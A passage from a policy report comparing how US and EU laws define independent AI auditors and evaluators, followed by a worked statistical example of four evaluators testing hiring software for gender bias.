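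A public register would help reveal selective publication. Developers would register every evaluation when it began and record its planned questions, contract terms, and any refused requests or redactions. After a few years, researchers could see how many evaluations never led to a report, and whether evaluators that published criticism later received less access.

Researchers could measure the effect of hiring itself by adapting the experiment for comparing developers' teams with outside ones. They would let a randomly selected group of companies choose their own evaluators and assign evaluators to the rest. With the companies' agreement, they could also plant known faults in the systems or records. Forensic laboratories use similar tests, sometimes hiding them among ordinary cases so that staff do not know when they are being tested.

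The researchers would count how many of the planted faults each evaluator recorded in its private notes and how many it published. If evaluators chosen by the company recorded as many faults as the others but published fewer, their dependence on the company would be suppressing findings. If both groups published nearly everything they found, access would deserve more attention than who picked the evaluator.

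A trial of this kind could not give a clear answer about frontier developers because there are too few of them. Hiring software is a more practical place to start, because it has many more vendors and users, and New York City already requires regular bias audits. The city would have to assign some of the auditors itself.

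## How laws and public commitments define an evaluator

A lawmaker who requires an outside evaluation has to say who may carry it out. Researchers can leave open whether a hired consultant is a second or a third party, but an employer facing a fine needs to know whether a particular firm's report will satisfy the law. Evaluators outside the legal definition, such as a university group or a newspaper, can often still test a product, but nobody has to give them data or answer their questions.

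### New York City's definition

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, its law on hiring software, since July 2023. The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement on the matters the audit covers. They disqualify anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the software, so a vendor cannot audit its own product. They also disqualify anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a direct or material financial interest in either. An auditor needs no licence, and the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor.

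Most employers seem never to have considered who counts as an auditor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the documents the law requires employers to publish. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software.

Wright and colleagues could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a score meets this test if the employer relies on nothing else, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its software meets the test and does not have to publish its reasoning. An employer whose recruiters can ignore the scores might decide that it needs no audit, even if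 they almost never do, and only someone with the employer's records could show that it was wrong.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found wide disagreement about who was a legitimate auditor. They also found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The law requires employers to have an audit but doesn't give auditors a right to the records.

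Enforcement did little to fill these gaps. The State Comptroller's review, published in December 2025, found that the city's consumer protection department had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. So few complaints would be expected if applicants rarely know that software has scored them.

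The law depended more on its definition of the software, and on somebody checking how employers applied it, than on its test of independence. A stricter test would not have fixed most of these problems.

### Illinois: annual audits of frontier developers

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rule to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the governor signed the Act on 6 July and that the annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The audit rule would almost certainly not cover the screening vendor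 or the employer.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in outside experts. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

The Act's definitions do not explain "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would surely count. It is less clear whether the term covers a large consulting contract or the free model access that some evaluators receive. The Act treats personal ties more lightly, requiring only that the auditor report its staff's conflicts of interest and how it managed them. The audit provisions also set no cooling-off period before an auditor can take a job with the developer.

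The Act limits the audit to Section 10, which covers the duty to publish and follow a safety framework, the reports that accompany new models, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor does not have to check whether a developer reported serious incidents within 72 hours, because that duty is in Section 15. Levi and colleagues and the law firm Cooley (2026) describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act.

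Developers also write the framework themselves, including the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous. A developer with weak thresholds could follow them and receive a good report. The public could at least read the framework and judge the thresholds.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention access to weights or permission to run tests. An auditor could argue that a test was necessary, but "materials" suggests documents and records more than models. Illinois therefore guarantees what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access and leaves other kinds of access to negotiation.

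The Illinois General Assembly used a second term, "third-party evaluators", for outsiders who assess the models themselves. It set no qualifications for these evaluators and did not bar them from having ties to the developer. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties in its framework, and must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" when it releases a model. A developer could therefore rely on a company it partly owns to test for dangerous capabilities, even though the firm that checks its compliance must meet strict rules on independence.

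Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and material whose release could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials receive the redacted copy and can request further access, but the Act allows redactions there too. The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to hold some, though it does not clearly entitle officials to them.

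These terms give readers more information than a brochure that mentions an audit. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the kinds of information it reviewed, the people involved and any material deviations from Section 10. But the developer, not the auditor, explains the redactions. METR's assessment of Anthropic was better in this respect, because METR could say whether its conclusions depended on evidence that readers could not see.

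Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one, so they can fix problems early. This is sensible advice, but Section 10 does not require a developer to publish a trial audit or keep the same auditor afterwards, so a company could try several firms and retain the most accommodating one. Cooley advises companies to consider the role of legal privilege, which can keep lawyers' communications confidential, because audit findings could become evidence in investigations or lawsuits.

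Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act. A company that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of revenue, and it is a much smaller share for the leading developers, which earn far more. The federal government might also challenge the law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement leaves Illinois more exposed to such a challenge than California or New York, whose frontier AI laws do not require audits.

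### California: a register of auditors

California has started with rules for auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that under SB 813 a state agency will convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, and that AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

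Before AB 1405 became law, it dealt with employment more directly than the Illinois Act does. The version summarised by CalMatters, a California news organisation, barred people from negotiating for or accepting a job with a company while taking part in its audit. It also barred audits by anyone with a financial, business or employment tie that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. A registered auditor could not retaliate against its employees for whistleblowing, and an auditor that broke the rules could lose its place on the register.

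The METR employee who discussed a job with Anthropic during METR's assessment illustrates the difference. Disclosing and managing that conflict might be enough under Illinois's audit rules. The version of AB 1405 that CalMatters summarised would have required the employee to leave the audit or stop the talks, if the bill covered METR's work as an audit.

The register's scope matters a great deal to outsiders. The Transparency Coalition, whose experts testified at hearings on the California bills, writes that AB 1405 prohibits unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting an AI audit. A 2025 analysis for the California Legislature defined a "covered audit" more narrowly, as one that state law requires an independent third party to conduct. The university group could publish its paired-résumé tests without registering under the narrower definition, but under the broader one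 it might have to register or avoid calling its work an audit.

The register would also have little use at first under the narrow definition, since California's frontier law requires no audits. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, describes the two laws as a first step towards future audit requirements. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, a coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature, arguing that it imposed mandatory audits before comprehensive standards were in place. That argument is stronger against an immediate audit requirement than against a register, which could help to identify the competent auditors that such a requirement would need.

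Virginia may go further and license auditors. Its legislature has told a technology commission to study licensing and recommend a law, which the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider in early 2027. Licensing would let a state check auditors' competence before they took work, but it could exclude small non-profit evaluators if the fees were high or the tests suited only large firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore treats quality standards and a rapid increase in the number of auditors as problems to solve together.

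### The White House accord

At the federal level, outside audits of frontier developers depend on a two-page voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term President Trump has adopted for AI, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses the name "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

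The accord has four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models during training and deployment, and an internal team that checks whether the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The four layers do not include publishing the auditor's findings.

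The word "or" apparently lets a company hire either an auditor, who might check whether staff followed the monitoring procedure, or an evaluator, who might try to get a model past the monitors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for all such work and calls it an open technical and policy challenge. A broad term is useful in a survey of proposals, but a commitment that uses one lets each signatory decide what it has promised.

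The companies have since agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

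The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. The auditor might be asked to help write those standards, and would then be assessing its own work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the organisations under audit may write the industry's rules.

Desai (2026), an auditing executive, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not establish who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with reviews of very different rigour. Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, independent review of the auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation.

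Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so these remedies would probably bring the firm customers and keep out some competitors. The complaint is still sound, because the four layers contain no equivalent of Illinois's bans on financial interests and on fees that depend on the result, and both bans would fit in a two-page document. Accreditation deserves more caution, because an accredited firm may understand internal controls well but know little about testing models. Desai accepts that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

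Trump described the accord as "morally binding", and Duball reports no mechanism for enforcing it. A company also seems unable to use it to comply with Illinois law. Illinois lets developers follow a federal standard instead of its own rules only if that standard includes equivalent incident reporting and audits.

### The European Union's separate categories

The EU has several legal categories of evaluator. They differ in who chooses the evaluator and in what it can see.

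Under the AI Act, software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is a high-risk system, but its provider, the screening vendor in the example, assesses its own compliance without an outside evaluator. The vendor checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and registers the product in an EU database. Under amendments agreed in 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027, more than a year later than planned. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

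Some high-risk systems must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. For biometric systems such as face recognition, the provider must use one unless it has fully applied recognised technical standards. A notified body must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors. It must not have helped design the system, and it must not offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. The provider usually chooses the body and pays its fees, which ISO/IEC's definition of a third party allows.

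A notified body also has stronger rights of access than an Illinois auditor. It can examine the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. If other evidence isn't enough, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. Vendors of hiring software don't face this examination, although a biased screening product could affect far more people than many biometric systems. Regulators can investigate a vendor later, but an employer that buys the product on its first day of sale has only the vendor's assessment.

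For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies partly on its Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to use qualified independent external evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or a proper search finds nobody suitable. The listed qualifications cover expertise, technical skill, information security and confidentiality, but set no limits on funding or shareholdings. Signatories also promise to give some outside evaluators free access after a model's release, and not to retaliate legally against those who test in good faith. Because the access terms are general, researchers have proposed graded Access Levels to make them more precise.

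Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or to the source code, and the developer can be fined for refusing. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began in August 2026. These evaluations are meant for cases where the developer's own information is insufficient or there is a serious risk to investigate, so most models will never receive one.

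The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, separates auditing from consulting, two jobs that American laws tend to combine. Article 37 requires the largest platforms to pay for an annual compliance audit. The auditor cannot have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The same firm cannot do the audits for more than ten consecutive years. The Illinois Act lacks these limits on consulting and long relationships.

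Article 40 lets vetted researchers obtain platforms' internal data to study systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights. To qualify, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. A regulator in the platform's home country decides whether a request meets these conditions. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it does not choose who does the research. The researchers must publish their results free of charge.

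LinkedIn, for example, is large enough to fall under these rules. Its Article 37 auditor could examine whether LinkedIn had properly assessed the risk of discrimination. A vetted researcher could ask for data on whether men and women see different job adverts, even if LinkedIn and its auditor had never considered the question. Neither would gain a right to see the scores that an employer advertising there gives to résumés.

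The table compares the main terms. California is absent because its two laws regulate auditors without themselves requiring an audit.

| Instrument | Who qualifies | Barred ties | Guaranteed access | Who selects and pays | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Anyone capable of impartial judgement | Work on the software; a job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor | None | Employer or vendor | Summary of the results |
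| Illinois SB 315 | A third party with demonstrated competence and experience of using frontier-safety specialists | A financial interest on either side; fees that depend on the result | All "reasonably necessary" materials, under the developer's security rules | Developer | Summary and redacted report |
| White House accord | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, not defined | None listed | None specified | Developer | No requirement |
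| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Bodies approved by a national authority | Design work, conflicting consultancy, ties to the provider or its competitors | Documents and data; the model if other evidence is insufficient | Provider, in most cases | Certificate details in an EU database, with exceptions |
| EU Code of Practice | External evaluators with relevant expertise and secure systems | Must be independent; listed qualifications do not cover money | "Adequate" access, information and time | Developer selects; payment left open | Summary of the developer's safety report, where necessary |
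| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Organisations with proven expertise and objectivity | Recent related consulting; over ten years of audits; fees that depend on the result | All relevant data and premises; answers to questions | Platform | Audit report, without confidential material |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers at research organisations | Commercial interests | Data for an approved study of systemic risk | Regulator approves; researchers find funding | Research results, free of charge |

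### Rights for the evaluators in the hiring example

The hired audit firm has the clearest legal role, but that role depends on what the law requires it to audit. In New York City, the firm can examine the screening product but has no right to the employer's data. In Illinois, it would have a right to the model developer's records only, and the audit would cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. No US law in the table both covers the relevant subject and gives the firm the access it needs.

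Some laws protect a model developer's own evaluators from retaliation. Illinois legislation covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report violations. Connecticut has adopted comparable protections in SB 5, which Wilson Sonsini says took effect in part on 1 October 2026. These laws treat developers' staff as a source of evidence worth protecting, even though the staff are not independent. But an engineer at the screening vendor who found that the product marked women down would have to rely on other laws.

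Under the EU AI Act, a vendor of hiring software officially evaluates its own product, while New York's Local Law 144 bars the vendor from doing so. New York's rule guards better against self-interest, but the EU's covers more of the product. The EU requires the vendor to consider data quality, accuracy and human oversight, whereas a New York audit can consist of little more than comparing selection rates or scores between groups. An employer choosing software would benefit from both kinds of evaluation.

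The employer, as a customer, has a strong interest in accurate results but few rights to test the product. Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for having an audit, even if the vendor holds much of the necessary information. Under the AI Act, the vendor will have to tell the employer how accurate the product is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. The employer will then have to monitor the product in use. Of these instruments, the AI Act's disclosure requirement comes closest to providing the upstream information that Kalkar and colleagues want, but it gives the employer the vendor's figures without the means to check them.

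University researchers gain the most from Article 40, but it applies only to very large platforms and search engines. None of these laws would entitle them to the vendor's test results or the employer's hiring records. Journalists are entitled to even less, because they cannot become vetted researchers unless they also belong to a research organisation. Article 40 separately gives some non-profit researchers access to public data, but that would not include résumé scores.

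Applicants receive information about decisions but have no role in evaluating the system. New York employers must notify applicants at least ten business days before using the software. The AI Act will let applicants ask an employer to explain the software's part in a decision that significantly affects them, and to complain to a regulator. An explanation could show an applicant that the software misread their résumé, but they would need other people's results to see a pattern.

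A city or state could extend the Article 40 arrangement to hiring. Researchers would apply to a regulator for anonymised applications, scores and decisions from employers that use screening software, and would have to protect the data and publish their findings. Employers could reasonably object to the cost and to the risk of exposing applicants, so the regulator would need to limit each request to what the study required. The regulator would also decide which software the law covered, so no employer could avoid scrutiny by privately deciding that its own was exempt.

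## Designing first-party and third-party evaluations of the same system

Laws on AI audits mostly specify who may evaluate a system and leave the design of the test to the evaluator. In the hiring example, four evaluators might all worry that the screening product is harder on women than on men. If each designs its test around a claim it can check, rather than around the data it happens to have, they will run four different tests. All the numbers in this example are invented.

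| | Vendor's team | Employer | Hired auditor with logs | Unhired researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Changing a man's name to a woman's does not lower the score | Men and women who apply here get through screening at similar rates | The software does not cause the gap in this employer's results | The product treats men's and women's names alike for an ordinary customer |
| Evidence | Scores for real résumés from the version about to go on sale | Six months of its own applications and decisions | Logs of scores, cut-offs, versions and recruiters' decisions | "Advance" or "reject" for fictitious applications to a made-up vacancy |
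| Method | Score each résumé twice, changing only the name | Compare pass rates within each job | Compare rates at each stage, then rerun résumés with the names changed | Assign names at random and compare pass rates |
| Sample | 5,000 résumés, 500 for each of ten types of job | 4,000 applicants | 4,000 decisions; 500 résumés rerun | 1,560 applications per group |
| Main threat to validity | The team may choose settings that flatter the product | Men and women may apply for different jobs | The client may supply incomplete logs | The product may change during the test |
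| Strongest conclusion allowed | In this version, at default settings, the name alone moves the average score by less than half a point | Women got through less often, and the jobs they applied for do (or do not) explain it | At this employer, in these six months, most of the gap arose after the software had scored the applicants | In these 32 days, at the researcher's settings, a woman's name lowered the chance of advancing |

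### The vendor's team

The vendor can run its own product as often as it likes, so its team can score every résumé under both names and subtract one score from the other. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the differences have a standard deviation of 4 points, partly because a language model may score the same text slightly differently each time. The number of résumés needed is about 7.85 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (smallest difference worth detecting)². The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.842, the values for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power).

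To detect a difference of half a point, the team needs 7.85 × 16 ÷ 0.25, or about 500 résumés. It needs that many for each type of job because, if the results were combined, a bias against women in engineering could cancel out a bias against men in nursing.

"No significant difference" alone would not support the vendor's claim, since a test on 20 résumés would rarely detect a real difference. The team should report a confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data. With 500 résumés, the 95% interval extends about 0.35 points on either side of the measured difference. If résumés with women's names score 0.1 points lower on average in the test, the true gap is probably below 0.45 points.

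A résumé can reveal sex in ways other than the name. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2018 report that Amazon's experimental recruiting tool had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". A test that swapped only the names would have missed this. The vendor therefore needs a second set of pairs in which, for example, "women's chess club" becomes "chess club".

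### The employer

In the employer's records, 1,000 of 2,000 men (50%) and 900 of 2,000 women (45%) passed screening, so the impact ratio is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, above the four-fifths threshold. But the gap is probably not due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 8 percentage points. The four-fifths rule measures the size of a gap but doesn't account for the number of applicants, so an employer can satisfy it and still have a real difference to explain.

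The four-fifths rule has also just lost much of its official backing. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, has approved the withdrawal of the guidelines that contain the rule. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026), the vote on 8 December was 2–1, and employers can still be liable for hiring methods that disproportionately exclude one group. The National Law Review notes that the EEOC has said the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

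*Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) reports that experts advise employers to keep checking for such gaps, even though the Justice Department concluded in June that the EEOC's long-standing interpretation of disparate impact liability is unconstitutional. In any case, an employer should report the two rates and the interval, not just whether it passed.

The employer still has to find out what caused the gap. Suppose screening passes 60% of applicants for sales jobs and 40% for office jobs, with no difference between men and women in either. If 1,000 men apply for each, 600 + 400 = 1,000 of the 2,000 pass. If 500 women apply for sales jobs and 1,500 for office jobs, 300 + 600 = 900 of the 2,000 pass. The whole gap then comes from which jobs men and women applied for, and the software may have treated everybody alike. But if the employer's adverts steered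 women towards office jobs, comparing pass rates within each job would not reveal that.

### Separation and pre-registration for insiders

The vendor and the employer already have good data, but their teams can choose which analysis to report after seeing the results. Suppose the product's true pass rates are 50% for applications with men's names and 45% for those with women's, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A single test has a 20% chance of missing it. A team that runs three independent tests and publishes only the most favorable result has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of being able to report "no significant gap" without falsifying anything.

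Pre-registration makes this much harder. Before running the test, the team writes down the claim, the product version, the settings, the sample, the analysis and the size of gap that would count as a problem. It should give a copy of the plan to somebody outside the company, such as a large customer, because a team could quietly rewrite a plan that only it holds. The team can still explore the data afterwards if it labels those results as unplanned. The plan should also commit the vendor to a response, such as delaying the release if a woman's name lowers the score by more than half a point.

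Separation from the product team protects the evaluators from pressure to soften the result. They should report to a manager who is not responsible for sales or release dates. The product's engineers should not see the test résumés in advance, or they could tune the product to them. The engineers need to see the failures afterwards to fix them, so the evaluators will need new résumés for the next version. At the employer, the analyst could report to internal audit instead of the head of recruitment, whose decisions the analyst is examining.

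A vendor with six engineers probably can't afford a separate evaluation team. A small vendor should start with pre-registration, because it takes little more than an afternoon of writing.

### The hired auditor with logs

Suppose the gap remains when the employer compares men and women who applied for the same jobs. The employer hires an auditor and hands over the logs from each stage.

| Stage | Men | Women | Ratio |
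|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,000 | 2,000 | |
| Scored above the cut-off | 1,040 (52%) | 1,020 (51%) | 0.98 |
| Approved by a recruiter, of those above the cut-off | 1,000 (96%) | 900 (88%) | 0.92 |

The software passed almost equal shares of men and women, and most of the gap appeared when recruiters reviewed its choices. A test of the software alone would have found almost no gap. The recruiters may have had good reasons that were not in the logs, so the auditor would still need to interview them.

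Equal shares don't prove that the software ignores names, because the women might have been better qualified. The auditor therefore takes 500 logged résumés, changes the names and runs both versions through the product at the employer's settings. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes doing similar work with a permanent tool that would run alongside an employer's applicant tracking system and explain individual decisions. Most fairness toolkits calculate differences between groups and leave the user to assemble the rest of the audit.

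The auditor must also check that the logs are complete, ideally against records that the recruitment department does not control. Suppose the employer's email system sent 4,300 confirmations to applicants but the logs contain only 4,000 applications. If all 300 missing applicants were women whom the employer rejected, the women's pass rate would be 900/2,300, or 39%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.78. The auditor should publish 0.78 as a lower bound or explain why the logs omit those 300 applicants.

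### The unhired researcher

The researcher buys the vendor's small-business plan, which screens 100 applications a day and shows only "advance" or "reject". The researcher then creates a vacancy inside the product, without advertising it, and sends it fictitious applications with randomly assigned names.

This approach isolates the software's effect and, unlike sending fictitious applications to real vacancies, doesn't waste recruiters' time. However, it can't show what cut-off any real employer uses.

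If the true pass rates are 50% and 45%, the number of applications needed in each group is:

7.85 × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.55] ÷ (0.5 − 0.45)² ≈ 1,560

The two groups together need 3,120 applications, which take 32 days at 100 a day. A researcher who wanted to detect only gaps large enough to reach the four-fifths threshold, such as 50% against 40%, would need about 385 applications per group and could finish in eight days.

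The vendor may update the product during those 32 days. If the gap was 10 points for the first 16 days and an update then removed it, the researcher would measure about 5 points, which describes neither version. The researcher can send equal numbers of men's and women's applications each day so that an update affects both groups equally. Resubmitting ten fixed résumés every day would help reveal an update but extend the test to 35 days. If the researcher then split the data at the update, they could detect only gaps of about 7 points or more in each half with the same reliability.

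Matched pairs would save most of the researcher's time. The researcher sends the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name, using two identical vacancies so that the product does not reject the second copy as a duplicate. Only pairs with different answers help measure the gap, and most pairs will get the same answer twice. Suppose only the man's copy advances in 10% of pairs and only the woman's in 5%. The gap is still 5 points, but the researcher needs only about 7.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 470 pairs, which is 940 applications, or ten days' work. The saving depends on how consistently the product treats identical résumés, and pairing would save almost nothing if the answers were nearly random.

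The auditor would save more time by using logs, since it already has 4,000 real decisions with scores and version numbers. If the vendor lifts the daily limit, the auditor can also run 500 pairs in a day.

Fictitious applications cannot show how the product treats real applicants. If the product marks down gaps in employment, and women applicants have more of them, women would get through less often, but a test that changes only the names would reveal no difference. Fictitious applications also cannot show whether recruiters follow the scores, or whether the people the product rejects would have been good at the job.

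The details a researcher invents can also cause problems. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an unfunded audit of commercial AI tools, used a single phone number and Gmail addresses made from fictitious applicants' names. Someone might own one of those addresses. The author could not change the details afterwards without compromising the recorded results, and advises others to start with internet domains and phone numbers reserved for such purposes.

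### Version records, private tests and publication rights

The auditor and the researcher do not control the product, so they need protection against what the vendor might do with it. The most basic protection is a version record, which should identify the product version, underlying model, prompt and cut-off for every result. A hired auditor can require this record in the contract. A researcher without a contract can usually record only dates, settings and raw answers, but these would still let the vendor, or a court with access to the vendor's records, work out later which version produced the answers.

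Outsiders also need to keep most of their test résumés private, so that the vendor cannot tune later versions to them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends holding back part of a test set and suggests that impartial third parties are well suited to keeping it. For instance, the auditor might publish 50 synthetic pairs and keep 450 private. If the next version showed a gap of 1 point on the published pairs and 5 on the private ones, the vendor might have fixed the product's behavior only on the published pairs. With only 50 of those, chance could also explain the difference, so the auditor would need to check the confidence intervals or publish more pairs.

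A hired auditor should get the right to publish in writing before starting work, because that right matters most when the result is bad. The agreement should give the client a fixed period to point out errors and trade secrets, but no power to block the report. A researcher working without a client doesn't need this permission, but may have agreed to restrictions on publishing when accepting the account's terms.

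ISED favours openness by default but would give different readers different amounts of detail. The public might get the results and a general description, while the developer gets the exact inputs that caused a failure. Secrecy is sensible when a test has found a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, but much less justified for a gap in pass rates, which nobody can use in an attack.

### Filling in an audit card

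If all four evaluators published the sentence "we found no bias against women", readers could not tell which claim each had tested. *Audit Cards* proposes a standard form for reporting this missing context, which an evaluator can publish separately or add to an existing report. The form is based on 25 earlier papers and on interviews with experts.

The form covers six features of an audit: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed and received the results. Throughout, auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations. A short card for the hired auditor might read as follows.

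| Part of the card | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Two statisticians and a specialist in recruitment; first audit of this product |
| What | Screening at one employer, January to June; reruns on version 4.2 only. Out of date once the vendor changes the model or the employer moves the cut-off |
| How | Pass rates at each stage; 500 logged résumés rerun with the names changed |
| Access and resources | Logs and use of the product; no prompts, training data or model weights; 15 working days |
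| Integrity | The employer chose the firm and paid a fixed fee; it buys no other services from the firm and could not block publication |
| Review and communication | An outside statistician checked the code; public summary, full report to the employer and vendor, address for corrections |
| Justification | Separate stages, because one overall rate would not show where the gap arose |
| Assumptions | The software can infer sex from the first names; the 500 résumés are typical of the rest |
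| Limitations | Logs lack 300 applications; version 4.1, in use until April, was no longer available; no test of age or disability |

The "integrity" entry would be very different on the vendor's card, where the vendor should disclose whether its head of product saw the results before publication. If the vendor left this out, a reader would at least notice that it was missing.

Few evaluators provide this information. *Audit Cards* scored 20 reports on frontier AI, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on each part of the form. The reports averaged 1.25 for what was evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. None stated when its results would go out of date. Of 21 governance frameworks, only eight required or recommended reporting on integrity, and only two on access.

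Completing a full card takes time, which could burden a small evaluator, and nobody can verify every entry. The scores also measure disclosure, not quality. Still, the invented card takes up less than a page, and its last line is a better guide to how far to trust the audit than the headline result.

### Legal and account risks for unhired researchers

If the vendor closed the researcher's account after 20 days, the researcher would have 1,000 applications per group, and the chance of detecting the 5-point gap would fall from 80% to about 61%.

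*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports cases of such account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted images. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

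Researchers also risk being sued. In the United States, a company might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to a computer, or under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers bypassing technical protections. How these laws apply to tests of AI models is uncertain. The researcher in the hiring example pays for the account and bypasses nothing, so the most obvious problem is breach of contract, if the vendor's terms forbid false information or the publication of test results.

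Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers respond to the risks by choosing safer topics or sharing results only with close contacts. The evidence comes from informal discussions with colleagues who had done such research, so it leaves out anyone the risks had deterred entirely.

### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies voluntarily make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules for disclosing flaws. It would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, explain how to appeal, and restore accounts it wrongly suspended.

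In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, stay within the agreed scope, avoid harming users and leave other people's data alone. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Anybody who followed the rules could claim the legal protection without the company's prior approval, but would have to justify their conduct if challenged. A company could let universities or non-profits approve researchers for accounts, as the University of Michigan has done for research on Meta's user data.

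The 90-day delay suits security flaws, because it gives a company time to fix them before criminals can use them, but it is less suitable for the hiring test. After 32 days of testing and 90 of waiting, the researcher would publish about four months after starting, when the tested version may no longer be in use. A shorter delay seems better for a measured bias, since the vendor needs time to check the result but keeping it secret doesn't protect anyone from attack.

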